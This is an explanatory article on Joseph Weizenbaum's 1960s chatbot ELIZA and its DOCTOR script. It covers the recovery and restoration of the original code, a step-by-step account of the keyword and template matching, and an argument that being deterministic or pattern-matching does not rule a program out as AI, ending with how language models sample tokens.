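# ELIZA and the ELIZA effect: does a deterministic pattern-matching chatbot count as AI?

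## ELIZA, its maker and the dispute over what to call it

ELIZA was a computer program that held typed conversations in English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s. It looked for keywords in what a user typed and built most of its replies by rearranging the user's words to fit templates. Weizenbaum described the program and printed a sample conversation in *ELIZA*, an article in the January 1966 issue of the journal *Communications of the ACM*.

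The user in the sample first types that men are all alike, and the program prints "IN WHAT WAY". She complains that they are always bugging "us" about something, and it prints a request for a specific example. She types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program returns "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Near the end, after saying her father is afraid of everybody, she types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there.

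People who know how ELIZA works still disagree about whether it is artificial intelligence. MIT News' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, a notice of a *Los Angeles Times* article of November 2026, repeats the usual description of ELIZA as "widely considered to be the first AI chatbot". Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, defends a theory under which it is "not an AI at all, and is only barely a chatbot". Jeff Shrager, an adjunct at Stanford, wrote one of the most copied imitations of the program.

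A chatbot is a program that converses with people. The word dates from the 1990s, so nobody called ELIZA a chatbot when it was new. ELIZA's technique comes from symbolic AI, the branch of the field that uses explicit symbols and rules written by people. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and today's other main chatbots, are trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and have no such list of rules for their replies. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person.

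### Weizenbaum and his machine

Weizenbaum (1923–2008) fled Nazi Germany with his family as a teenager and served as a US Army meteorologist in the Second World War. In the 1950s he programmed for General Electric and, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, helped create a system that automated the processing of bank checks. His first publication, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", appeared in a trade magazine in 1962. It describes a simple strategy for gomoku, a board game resembling Go, and opens with a jab at AI. Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time, and that the programmer's success can be measured by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on.

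A year later he published SLIP (Symmetric List Processor), a set of routines that programmers could call from an ordinary language such as Fortran to handle lists of symbols. Early AI research depended on list processing, and Weizenbaum acknowledged advice from Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who built computer models of neurosis, and Edward Feigenbaum, who was writing AI programs at Berkeley. SLIP won Weizenbaum an invitation to MIT, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025). Smithsonian magazine gives the year of his arrival as 1963, while Shrager's dates imply 1964.

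At MIT, Weizenbaum joined Project MAC, a research program funded by the Defense Department, one of whose main aims was to show what interactive computing could do. Programmers at the time usually handed in a job and waited hours or days for the result. Project MAC's computer was an IBM 7094, an early transistorized machine that cost $2.9 million and gave its users 32k words of memory. It ran the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which let about thirty people work on it at once from typewriter terminals. The main language on CTSS was MAD (Michigan Algorithm Decoder), so Weizenbaum rebuilt SLIP to work with it and wrote ELIZA in the combination, MAD-SLIP. Users could not type a question mark, because CTSS treated it as a command to delete the line.

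### ELIZA, DOCTOR and the other scripts

ELIZA is a general program that reads a script, a list of keywords and rules for one kind of conversation. The therapist in the famous conversation is ELIZA running the DOCTOR script, which makes it respond roughly like a psychotherapist who follows Carl Rogers in letting the client lead. "A script is data", Weizenbaum wrote, and he already had scripts in Welsh and German. He named the program after Eliza Doolittle in *Pygmalion*, whose teacher trains her to speak like a lady, because users could keep improving ELIZA's speech too. But most people met ELIZA through DOCTOR, and the two names came to be used interchangeably.

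Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), of the research group Team ELIZA, document at least five major versions of ELIZA. The version labels are modern, since programmers in the 1960s seldom numbered them. The table is based on the evidence for each version in *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) and the comparison of the DOCTOR drafts in *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)* (Hay, 2024).

| Version | What sets it apart | Scripts |
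|---|---|---|
| 1965a | Splits the input only at periods and commas; known from flowcharts | None known |
| 1965b | Also splits at the word "but"; lets the user edit the script in mid-conversation | Two early drafts of DOCTOR |
| 1966 | Can give up on one keyword and try the next; the version in the published article | DOCTOR as published |
| 1967 | Can run several scripts together, with the help of an added programming language, OPL | ARITHM, F29, FIGURE |
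| 1968+ | Much more elaborate programming inside the scripts | SPACKS, INTRVW, FVP1 |

The ARITHM script tutored students in mathematics, and SPACKS took the user through a close reading of poetry by Barry Spacks. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital ran a script called YAPYAP, and somebody wrote one parodying Richard Nixon. By 1968 teachers at MIT had a manual for writing scripts. The source code for the two later versions is lost, so what Berry and colleagues know of them comes from surviving scripts, progress reports and user documentation.

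### What Weizenbaum built it for

ELIZA is commonly said to have been a mock therapist from the start, but Shrager disagrees. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed Weizenbaum for her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, wrote that he meant it to simulate, or caricature, the talk between a Rogerian analyst and a patient. According to Smithsonian magazine, he wanted to demonstrate technical capacity, and therapy was the easiest conversation for a machine to imitate. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what machines print, and wrote DOCTOR to demonstrate it.

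The 1966 article supports this reading. Its subtitle calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, and Weizenbaum sketches experiments he has in mind. One would lead subjects to believe that a person at another typewriter was writing the replies, then degrade the program in controlled steps to find when they stopped believing it. Another would tell subjects that they were talking to a machine and ask what they came to believe about it. In March 2024, ELIZAGEN, Shrager's website on the program's history, announced the discovery of an outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for a companion paper. The outline begins with conversations in which people think they have been understood, when the other party has grasped only a fragment.

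So Weizenbaum certainly had such research in mind, but it is harder to say whether that was why he built ELIZA. The proposed experiments take up one paragraph of the article. The five "fundamental technical problems" he lists all concern the handling of text and scripts, and his plans for a better ELIZA are mostly for a program that stores facts and draws inferences from them. He never finished the companion paper or ran the experiments. Shrager calls his own reading a hypothesis. A year later Lane and colleagues, including Shrager, found it unclear whether Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as an AI or as "a bit of an anti-AI".

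Weizenbaum's purpose in making ELIZA would not settle whether it counts as AI, because a psychologist's instrument can also be an AI program if it meets the definition in use. He expected readers to move ELIZA from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios once they saw how it worked, and he wrote the article to bring that about. He also warned, correctly, that DOCTOR, which was only an example, might "run away" with the point he wanted it to make.

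### The copies and the lost original

Weizenbaum published the DOCTOR script in full but not the code of ELIZA itself, so anyone who wanted the program had to rewrite it from his description. Bernie Cosell did so the same year. He worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm near MIT, and wanted to learn Lisp, the list-processing language that was becoming standard in AI. The firm later built much of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and Cosell's version spread over that network to other laboratories, while Weizenbaum's stayed on a machine that wasn't connected to it. For some fifty years people in the field thought ELIZA was a Lisp program. Reading the article would not have corrected them, because the DOCTOR script, with its nested parentheses, looks exactly like Lisp.

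The public got a different copy, an ELIZA that Shrager had written in BASIC in 1973. The magazine *Creative Computing* printed it in 1977, the year the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale. It was a couple of pages long, short enough for hobbyists to type in, and hundreds of further imitations descend from it. ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA* compares 27 versions by 13 design features. Cosell's version has the whole architecture of the original, but the BASIC versions and their relatives typically lack the memory for earlier remarks and the ranking of keywords. Someone who remembers ELIZA from a home computer therefore probably remembers a simpler program than the one Weizenbaum described.

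The original ELIZA program came to light in 2021. Shrager's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021) describes how he searched Weizenbaum's papers remotely with the help of Myles Crowley, an archivist at MIT. The first folder they opened in a set labeled "Computer Conversations" held a printout of ELIZA, 411 lines of MAD-SLIP, with a DOCTOR script attached. Weizenbaum's estate let Shrager release the code into the public domain.

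Getting it to run took three more years. Lane and colleagues had about 2,600 lines of code, including the routines underneath ELIZA, and typed in most of them by hand because text-recognition software could not read the faded print. They wrote substitutes for several missing functions and traced one crash to a single wrong character. On December 21, 2024, ELIZA ran again, on a software emulation of the IBM 7094 under a restored CTSS. By their count, 96 percent of the running code is exactly what they found on paper. The program still crashes if the user types a number, a bug they have kept as part of the historical object.

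They also used it to check the famous conversation. With a corrected copy of the 1966 script, the restored program reproduced the published replies except at two points, where the script relies on features that this earlier version lacks, so the replies are genuine output. The user's half is more doubtful. Marino and Berry report handwritten edits on archive copies of the dialogue. They think Weizenbaum polished it for readers, but do not think he made it up. Shrager goes further and thinks it was almost certainly either constructed or a real conversation that was heavily cleaned up. Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher, suspects a small cheat in the last reply, about the boyfriend, because it is out of order according to the published script. Anthony Hay, a programmer who has rebuilt ELIZA in a modern language, answers on ELIZAGEN that the article describes a random choice at that point.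 The dialogue is good evidence of what ELIZA could print, but not of how people ordinarily talked to it.

### Four questions that run together

In much of the argument over ELIZA, people answer one question with evidence about another. The questions are whether it is AI, whether it understands, whether it is conscious, and how people treat it.

Whether ELIZA counts as AI depends on where one draws the boundary of the category, and that boundary need not depend on whether a program understands anything. Shrager does not consider ELIZA to be AI, but he readily applies the term to the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. One can agree with him about the Logic Theorist without supposing that it knew what a theorem was.

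Understanding depends on what a program can do with what a person tells it. Weizenbaum proposed a test for it, the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears, and he did not claim that ELIZA could pass. Whether the program is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all, is a separate question that the 1966 article does not discuss. Answering it would not settle whether the program understands, since a dog presumably has experiences but cannot follow an argument.

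Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he later told of a secretary who asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. People now call this response the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with more understanding or feeling than its workings support. Such reports are evidence about ELIZA's users, and other users reacted differently. Jeff Barnett, who helped look after a copy of the program at a computing company in the 1960s, recalled two psychology professors from the University of California, Los Angeles, who came to try DOCTOR. They laughed and kept calling it perfect, then explained that they meant perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy.

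## How ELIZA turned a typed sentence into a reply

In *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, Hay calls ELIZA "quite a simple program" and finds that eight pages of the 1966 article describe its algorithm almost completely. The program looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, compares the sentence with templates the script lists under that keyword, and fills in a reply. If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or, now and then, a sentence it built from something the user typed earlier. The article is vague about when ELIZA reuses earlier input this way, and readers could not work it out until the code was found.

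### Finding the keyword

The user types one or more sentences and presses the carriage return twice. The program then reads the text from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of the script's keywords. Very few of the words people type are keywords, so Weizenbaum designed failed searches to take little computer time. A routine converts each word to a number from 0 to 127 ("always" gives 14), and the program checks only the keywords filed under that number, never more than two. The largest dictionary he had tried held about fifty keywords.

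Some dictionary entries carry a substitution, which the program makes immediately. In DOCTOR, MY and YOUR swap, I and ME become YOU, and YOU becomes I. AM becomes ARE, so "I am" turns into YOU ARE. "You are" turns into I ARE, but this usually doesn't appear in the reply because the reply templates supply their own AM. If an entry contains only a substitution, like ME = YOU, the word doesn't count as a keyword in any later step.

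A sentence may contain several keywords, so the script can give each one a rank, a number that determines which one the program uses. A keyword without a number has rank 0. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". If I and EVERYBODY had the same rank, the program would use the earlier word, I, and print something like YOU SAY YOU KNOW EVERYBODY LAUGHED AT YOU. He thought that people who talk about "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind, so he ranked those words higher. The program can then reply by asking who the user is thinking of. As it scans the sentence, the program stores the keywords it finds in a list called the keystack. It puts a keyword that outranks all the earlier ones at the top and any other at the bottom.

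ELIZA uses commas and periods to reduce the input to one phrase. When it reaches one of these marks, it deletes everything before the mark if it has not yet found a keyword, and everything after it if it has. From "It's true. I am unhappy" it keeps the second sentence, and from "I need some help, that much seems certain" it keeps the first clause. This means it can miss the highest-ranked keyword in the input. COMPUTER and MACHINE have rank 50 in DOCTOR, far above every other keyword, yet a user who typed "My mother is well, but my computer frightens me" could get TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, because the scan stops at the comma.

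### Templates for sentences and templates for replies

Weizenbaum explains the next step by imagining a foreigner who has a good ear but knows little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and answers, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The form "How long have you been ...?" works for almost anything that can follow "I am". ELIZA does the same with two templates. The sentence has to fit the first, called a decomposition rule, which splits it into numbered parts. The second, called a reassembly rule, gives the wording of the reply, with numbers showing where those parts go.

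| Notation | Found in | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decomposition rule | Any number of words, including none |
| 1, 2, 3 and so on | Decomposition rule | Exactly that many words |
| (*WANT NEED) | Decomposition rule | One word, which must be one of those listed |
| (/FAMILY) | Decomposition rule | One word that carries the tag FAMILY in the script |
| 1, 2, 3 and so on | Reassembly rule | Insert the part of the sentence with that number |
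| =WHAT | Either place | Continue with the rules for the keyword WHAT |
| PRE | Reassembly rule | Rewrite the sentence, then continue with another keyword's rules |
| NEWKEY | Reassembly rule | Give up on this keyword and try the next one on the keystack |

The sentence "It seems that you hate me" fits the decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME). Part 1 is IT SEEMS THAT, part 2 is YOU, part 3 is HATE and part 4 is ME. The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) drops part 1 and gives WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The stricter rule (0 YOU 1 ME) would also fit this sentence, but not "It seems you hate and love me", which has three words between "you" and "me". Weizenbaum leaves the pronouns unchanged here for simplicity, but in a real run DOCTOR has already changed the words to I HATE YOU by this stage, so the corresponding rule in the script is (0 I 0 YOU).

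The program tries a keyword's decomposition rules in the order the script lists them and uses the first that fits. A script writer therefore puts specific rules first and a catch-all last. The keyword I has twelve rules, beginning with wanting and needing and ending with (0), which fits any text. The reply for (0) is YOU SAY 1, where part 1 is the whole sentence.

Most decomposition rules come with several replies, which the program uses in turn. It stores a number in front of the list to mark its place, and starts again when it reaches the end. In the published conversation, the user says she is depressed, and the program replies I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED. She then types that she is unhappy. That sentence matches the same rule, which covers SAD, UNHAPPY, DEPRESSED and SICK, so the program prints the next reply on the list, DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY.

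With links, the script writer doesn't have to copy the same replies for many words. HOW and WHEN point to WHAT. ALIKE and SAME point to DIT, a made-up keyword that no user would type, which holds questions about resemblances. Linked keywords also share one position in the list of replies. "Men are all alike" gets the first reply under DIT, IN WHAT WAY, and nine replies later "You are like my father in some ways" gets the second, WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE. A rule's list of replies can also include a link. "Am I sick" can get DO YOU BELIEVE YOU ARE SICK or, through a link, WHY DO YOU ASK, depending on how often the user has typed something of that form.

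PRE handles contractions. In "He says I'm depressed much of the time", the scan turns I'M into YOU'RE. The rule for I'M then rewrites the text as YOU ARE DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME and passes it to the rules for I. This text matches the pattern (0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0), with DEPRESSED as part 5 and MUCH OF THE TIME as part 6. The reply template uses only part 5, so the reply expresses regret about the depression but omits how often it occurs.

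NEWKEY lets a script test for a phrase rather than a single word. LIKE has rank 10 in DOCTOR because Weizenbaum wanted the program to pick up comparisons, but people also use "like" as a verb. The first rule under LIKE requires AM, IS, ARE or WAS somewhere before LIKE. "I like my dog" fails that rule, so the catch-all rule applies NEWKEY, which sends the program back to the keystack for the next keyword. That keyword is I, although MY has a higher rank. The program had put I on the stack first, then LIKE on top because it outranked I, then MY at the bottom because it didn't outrank LIKE. The reply is YOU SAY YOU LIKE YOUR DOG. Weizenbaum knew that the order below the top keyword was imperfect but still called it useful and interesting.

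Berry and colleagues credit NEWKEY and the keystack with giving ELIZA "sophisticated contextual memory", which seems too generous because, as their article describes it, the keystack holds only keywords from the current sentence. The features help a script writer more than they help the program recall a conversation. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum’s 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, the page for his reconstruction, Hay helped show that the 1966 ELIZA is Turing complete. With a suitable script and enough memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, though DOCTOR uses very little of that power.

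If the scan finds no keyword, or NEWKEY empties the stack, the program uses NONE, an entry that every script must have. In the DOCTOR script, NONE contains four remarks that fit nearly any conversation, including PLEASE GO ON and WHAT DOES THAT SUGGEST TO YOU.

### The boyfriend and the bullies

The user's third remark in the published conversation, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," illustrates how the scan works.

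| Read | In the script | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| WELL | No entry | None |
| Comma | Delimiter | Deletes WELL, because there is no keyword yet |
| MY | MY = YOUR, rank 2 | Changes MY to YOUR and puts the keyword on the stack |
| BOYFRIEND MADE | No entry | None |
| ME | ME = YOU | Changes ME to YOU, with nothing added to the stack |
| COME HERE | No entry | None |
| Period | Delimiter | Ends the scan |

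The text is now YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE, and the only keyword is MY. The first decomposition rule under MY is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), which matches only if a word tagged FAMILY appears somewhere after YOUR. DOCTOR tags eight words as FAMILY, including WIFE but not HUSBAND or BOYFRIEND, so this rule fails. The program then tries (0 YOUR 0), which matches. Part 1 is empty, part 2 is YOUR, and part 3 is BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The first reply under this rule is (YOUR 3), so the program prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The next sentence to match the same rule would get WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR, followed by its own part 3.

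The program has also made a second sentence, which the user does not yet see. Each script has a special entry called MEMORY that names one keyword for this purpose, and in DOCTOR it is MY. Whenever MY is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program fills in one of four extra templates and puts the result in a queue. This time it picks (DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR 3) and replaces the 3 with the same words about the boyfriend.

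Eleven more remarks follow, four of which add sentences to the queue. Then the user types "Bullies.", which contains no keyword. Weizenbaum wrote that in that case the program prints a stored sentence if "a certain counting mechanism" is in a particular state, but he gave no details. Hay found the mechanism in the recovered code. A counter starts at 1, goes up by one with each input, and returns to 1 after 4. The program prints a stored sentence only when the counter is at 4, which happens at the user's third input and every fourth input after that. "Bullies." is the fifteenth input, so the program takes the oldest sentence in the queue, the one about the boyfriend, and prints it.

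One remark earlier or later, the same word would have produced only I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY, the first stock remark. The choice of memory was also fortunate, because the next one in the queue came from "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother", where part 3 is just MOTHER. Depending on the template, the program would have printed LETS DISCUSS FURTHER WHY YOUR MOTHER, EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR MOTHER, BUT YOUR MOTHER, or a question ending in THE FACT THAT YOUR MOTHER. The published conversation ends before any of these could appear.

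In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum wrote that any continuity readers had noticed in the dialogue was an illusion, apart from the last reply, and that every other reply responds only to the input just before it. This is almost right, but the program also keeps track of its place in each list of replies, which is why the sentence about the user's father gets a different question about resemblance than the sentence about "men" did. It stores nothing else about the father or the men from one sentence to the next.

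### How a reply goes wrong

Lane and colleagues print a test session with the restored program in which one of them types "your foot itches" and gets the reply WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES. The scan changes YOUR to MY and finds no other keyword. The script has only one decomposition rule for this keyword, (0 MY 0), which puts FOOT ITCHES in part 3. The first reply template, (WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY 3), makes sense if part 3 is a thing, such as a foot. But the last 0 matches every word up to the end of the phrase, including the verb.

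Later in the session the user types "your spoon is too big" several times, and each time the program uses the next template in its list. It prints WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG, then ARE YOU WORRIED ABOUT SOMEONE ELSES SPOON IS TOO BIG. The third reply, REALLY, MY SPOON IS TOO BIG, is grammatical. The input and the rule are the same each time, so whether the reply is grammatical depends on the template.

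Substitution causes a different kind of error. English uses "you" as both subject and object, but the program always changes it to I, never to ME, so "I hate you" becomes YOU HATE I. DOCTOR has a rule for sentences like this, and its first reply, PERHAPS IN YOUR FANTASY WE HATE EACH OTHER, avoids the wrong pronoun. But the rule about wanting and needing comes earlier in the list, so under the published script, a user who typed "I want to help you" could be asked WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT TO HELP I.

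A program that parsed each sentence could avoid such mistakes, at least when the sentence was grammatical. Weizenbaum wrote in the 1967 article that he did not attempt this because people in conversation type fragments, which are often incomplete or incorrect. A method that depended on well-formed sentences would be of little use for such input. ELIZA can handle fragments such as "Bullies." and "My father."

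### The article and the recovered code

The program in the printout from Weizenbaum's papers is slightly earlier than the one the article describes. Hay (2024) dates the code to March 1965, six months before Weizenbaum submitted the article. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* puts the main program at around 230 lines, not counting the routines it calls.

Lane and colleagues found that this version has no PRE, no keystack and therefore no NEWKEY. It stores only the best keyword found so far, so if that keyword's rules fail, it has no other keyword to try. It can follow a link from one keyword to another, but not a link listed among the replies. Hay counted ten keywords in the published DOCTOR that use links in that position, five that use NEWKEY and two that use PRE.

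This explains why the restored program departed from the published conversation in two places. Given "He says I'm depressed", it printed "PRE" followed by a string of meaningless characters and sometimes crashed a few turns later, so the restorers typed "I am" instead of "I'm". Given "You are like my father in some ways", it printed the link itself, "= DIT", because it did not recognize the link as an instruction.

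The code treats the word "but" as a delimiter, along with the comma and the period. The article omits the rule for "but", although the conversation printed on its second page depends on it. The user types "You are not very aggressive", then adds after a "but" that she thinks the program doesn't want her to notice. ELIZA replies WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE. A program that followed the article's rules would have repeated her whole sentence with the pronouns reversed.

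Weizenbaum's article is also wrong that the program picks the template for a memory at random, or at least the earlier code does not bear this out. In the code, a routine chooses the template by converting the last word of the user's sentence to a number from 1 to 4. Peter Millican suspects that Weizenbaum cheated in the reply to "Bullies." The template used there is the last of the four in the published script, and Millican argues on ELIZAGEN that it should come first. But the restored program, which makes no random choice, gave the published reply with the templates in their published order. So HERE, the last word of the remark about the boyfriend, must select the fourth template, and Weizenbaum had no need to cheat. The lack of random choice also means, as Hay points out, that someone who types the same conversation again will get the same replies.

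A few of the program's limits come from the computer it ran on. The IBM 7094 stored text in blocks of six characters, and the notes on the recovered listing of Weizenbaum's program suggest that two keywords must differ somewhere in their first six letters. If that is right, this version would recognize COMPUTER in the published script but not COMPUTERS, which the script lists after it. The crash on numbers has a similar cause. SLIP, the set of list-handling routines, treats a number typed by the user as a pointer, or memory address. When the user types "you are 999 today", SLIP looks up an arbitrary location in memory, and the program usually crashes.

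The two drafts of DOCTOR on the same printout show Weizenbaum adding to the script as he went. The keyword WHAT has three replies in the earlier draft and nine in the later one, so a user who keeps asking questions waits longer for a repeat. The later draft also adds HOW and WHEN as links to WHAT. Hay sees in these changes a gradual improvement in hiding what the program doesn't understand, "almost as if it was built without a plan". In the article, Weizenbaum recommended working this way, starting with a modest set of keywords and letting the script grow with experience.

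### Teaching ELIZA

The recovered code shows how users could improve ELIZA's speech, the feature behind its name, which the article hardly explains. When a user types a plus sign, the program leaves the conversation and prints PLEASE INSTRUCT ME. It then accepts seven commands. Three add or replace rules and replies, one changes a keyword's rank, two display parts of the script, and START resumes the conversation. Users can also add a keyword without leaving the conversation by typing an asterisk. Pressing return on an empty line ends the session and saves the revised script.

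Lane and colleagues tried it by teaching the program to answer greetings. They added the keyword HI, with the rule (HI 0) and the reply (HELLO FROM 2). One of them typed "hi there you fun program you" and got HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I. Replacing YOU with I had made an already poor reply worse. They changed HELLO FROM to GOODBYE and typed "hi to all my friends". The program printed YOUR FRIENDS, because MY has rank 2 and HI had no rank. After they gave HI rank 9, it printed GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS.

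Teaching in this sense means writing rules, since conversation alone does not change the script. Users could still alter ELIZA in the middle of a conversation, and according to *The Mystery of ELIZA's Teachability*, no later copy is known to have kept the feature. Weizenbaum himself seems to have given it up. In the article, a user who types EDIT gets the time-sharing system's ordinary text editor with the current script open, and the program reads the script in again afterwards. The recovered code has no EDIT command. Lane and colleagues suppose that he abandoned the built-in commands because the system already had editors that could do the job.

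### The ELIZA of 1967

In the 1967 article, Weizenbaum first describes an addition to DOCTOR. The published script answers MAYBE the same way wherever it occurs, with replies such as YOU DON'T SEEM QUITE CERTAIN. In the newer version, a decomposition rule can record the subject of the conversation, and a later sentence can then trigger rules that apply only to that subject. In one example, the user gives a reason for something, and the program asks IS THAT THE REAL REASON. When the user types "Maybe", the program treats it as a no and prints WHAT IS A BETTER REASON THEN. A little later, the user complains of a headache, and the program suggests a psychological cause. This time the program treats "Maybe" as a yes and asks about treatment.

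He still thought the system could do little except produce plausible replies. It could keep simple tallies but not calculate or reason in any general way. So he replaced it with a new program, also called ELIZA. The new ELIZA had an evaluator, which could work out expressions of any complexity and store the results. It could also hold three scripts in memory at once and fetch others from disk.

Weizenbaum demonstrates the evaluator with a conversation about balls and spheres. The user types in facts in ordinary English, including that the area of a circle is pi times its radius squared, that the area of a sphere is pi times its diameter squared, and that the diameter of an object is twice its radius. The user then states that the radius of a ball is 10 and asks for the ball's area. The program has been given no formula for balls, so it replies that assuming a ball is a circle is consistent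 with what it has, and asks whether to go on. When the user types "no", it proposes that a ball is both a sphere and an object. The user types "yes", and the program prints 1256.6359.

The program needs both assumptions because the formula for a sphere uses the diameter, and it can get a diameter from a radius only through the rule about objects. It also keeps the answer, so when the user asks for the diameter of the ball, it prints 20 without asking another question. The user later introduces a globe, also with a radius of 10, but this time adds that a globe is a sphere and a sphere is an object, and the program gives the area at once. DOCTOR could not have used a fact this way, since it throws away everything the user types except the few sentences it queues for later.

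The conversation moves on to algebra. The user defines "board" to mean "plate", asks for three times the side of the board, and gets 30. The user calls this x, defines a function as x squared minus x, and gets 870. After teaching the program some German phrases, the user asks for x squared in German but types "is" for "ist", and the program replies I DIDN'T UNDERSTAND YOU. The user apologizes in German and repeats the question inside the apology, this time with "ist". The program finds the question and prints 900.

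The method of reading sentences had changed very little. The new script has about a dozen keywords, including WHAT, LET, CALL, DEFINE and COMPUTE, which it uses to turn English into expressions for the evaluator. It replaces "twice" with "2*" by the same kind of substitution that turns MY into YOUR. Weizenbaum acknowledged how narrow this made the script. "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" contains five of the keywords, but the program would answer that it didn't understand. He thought DOCTOR might manage a reply. He had designed DOCTOR to hide the limits of its understanding, but he wanted the new script to show them. Whether either script understood anything is a separate question.

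ELIZA had several scripts because a word can mean different things in different settings. Weizenbaum imagined a hospital where one script is used for a first interview and then calls up a more specialized one. "Tone" would probably mean muscle tone in the script for internal medicine and a sound in the script for the ear specialist. A specialized script could also send the patient back with an explanation. He compared this to splitting a large program into subroutines, smaller pieces that the main program calls as needed. A specialist with no time to write one enormous script might also manage a short one.

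Edwin Taylor, of MIT's Education Research Center, had written such a script for teaching. In it, a student has to explain how to set two clocks, in New York and San Francisco, to read the same time. The student suggests carrying a watch across the country, and the program responds that this works if the watch travels slowly enough. The student then proposes sending light signals in both directions from a halfway point, and the program prints a question about whether they will leave at the same time. The student types "Certainly", and the program prints AHA, I'VE GOT YOU. The student has used the idea of "the same time" in a method that is supposed to establish it. The student replies that both signals leave from the same point, and the program prints RIGHT.

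## Whether being deterministic or pattern-matching rules a program out as AI

Being deterministic or matching patterns doesn't rule a program out as AI, since many AI programs are deterministic and many work by matching patterns. A common argument against counting ELIZA as AI is that it is deterministic and only matches patterns. This is a fair description of ELIZA. A blog post, *eliza part 1* (2011), calls it "simply an elaborate text-generation engine" that searches for patterns in the user's text and recombines what it finds. But the post is making a point about understanding, which doesn't settle whether ELIZA is AI.

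### What "deterministic" means

A program is deterministic if its current state and input together determine its output and its next state. The state is everything the program has stored that can affect what it does next. If a deterministic program starts in the same state and receives the same sequence of inputs, it always produces the same sequence of outputs.

People often shorten determinism to "same input, same output", and ELIZA doesn't fit that version because it uses its replies in turn. Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024), in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, give the example of a user who keeps saying sorry until DOCTOR complains that it has already told the user not to apologize. The program has only moved to the next reply on a list, though it looks like someone losing patience. ELIZA is deterministic if we count its state as well as the input. That state includes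 its place in each list of replies, the queue of remembered remarks and the counter that controls the queue.

Until programmers could read the original code, they had some reason to doubt that ELIZA was deterministic, because Weizenbaum's article wrongly describes the choice of template for a remembered remark as random. Friedman and colleagues follow the article, and made their own version cycle through the templates so that it would be deterministic. Yet elsewhere in the same paper they call ELIZA "a deterministic program". It would be strange to say that ELIZA had some claim to be AI while people believed the choice was random, and lost that claim when Hay read the code.

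### Four programs compared

Chess programs have been standard examples of AI since the 1950s, and the same program counts as AI whether or not it is set up to play deterministically. A chess engine tries out sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move it finds. If it searches to a fixed depth on a single processor, with nothing stored from earlier searches, it always plays the same move in the same position. If it searches until a clock runs out, its move may vary, because it gets further on a faster machine.

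A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a case in which a customer-service program can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or refuse, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637. At 0.5 this rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453. The formula can't take a temperature of zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to pick the highest-scoring token every time. This is called greedy decoding. It uses no random numbers, and as long as the arithmetic comes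 out the same, so does the text.

Most chatbots instead sample from the probabilities. The software lays them end to end between 0 and 1, so looking up the order covers the range from 0 to 0.637 and escalating covers the range from 0.637 to 0.839. It then draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.7, for example, the chatbot escalates the case. But the number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a value called a seed. With the same seed, model and text so far, the draw and the choice are the same. Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it is imprecise to call such a model inherently stochastic. The generator's current position is part of the state and, like ELIZA's place markers, is hidden from the user.

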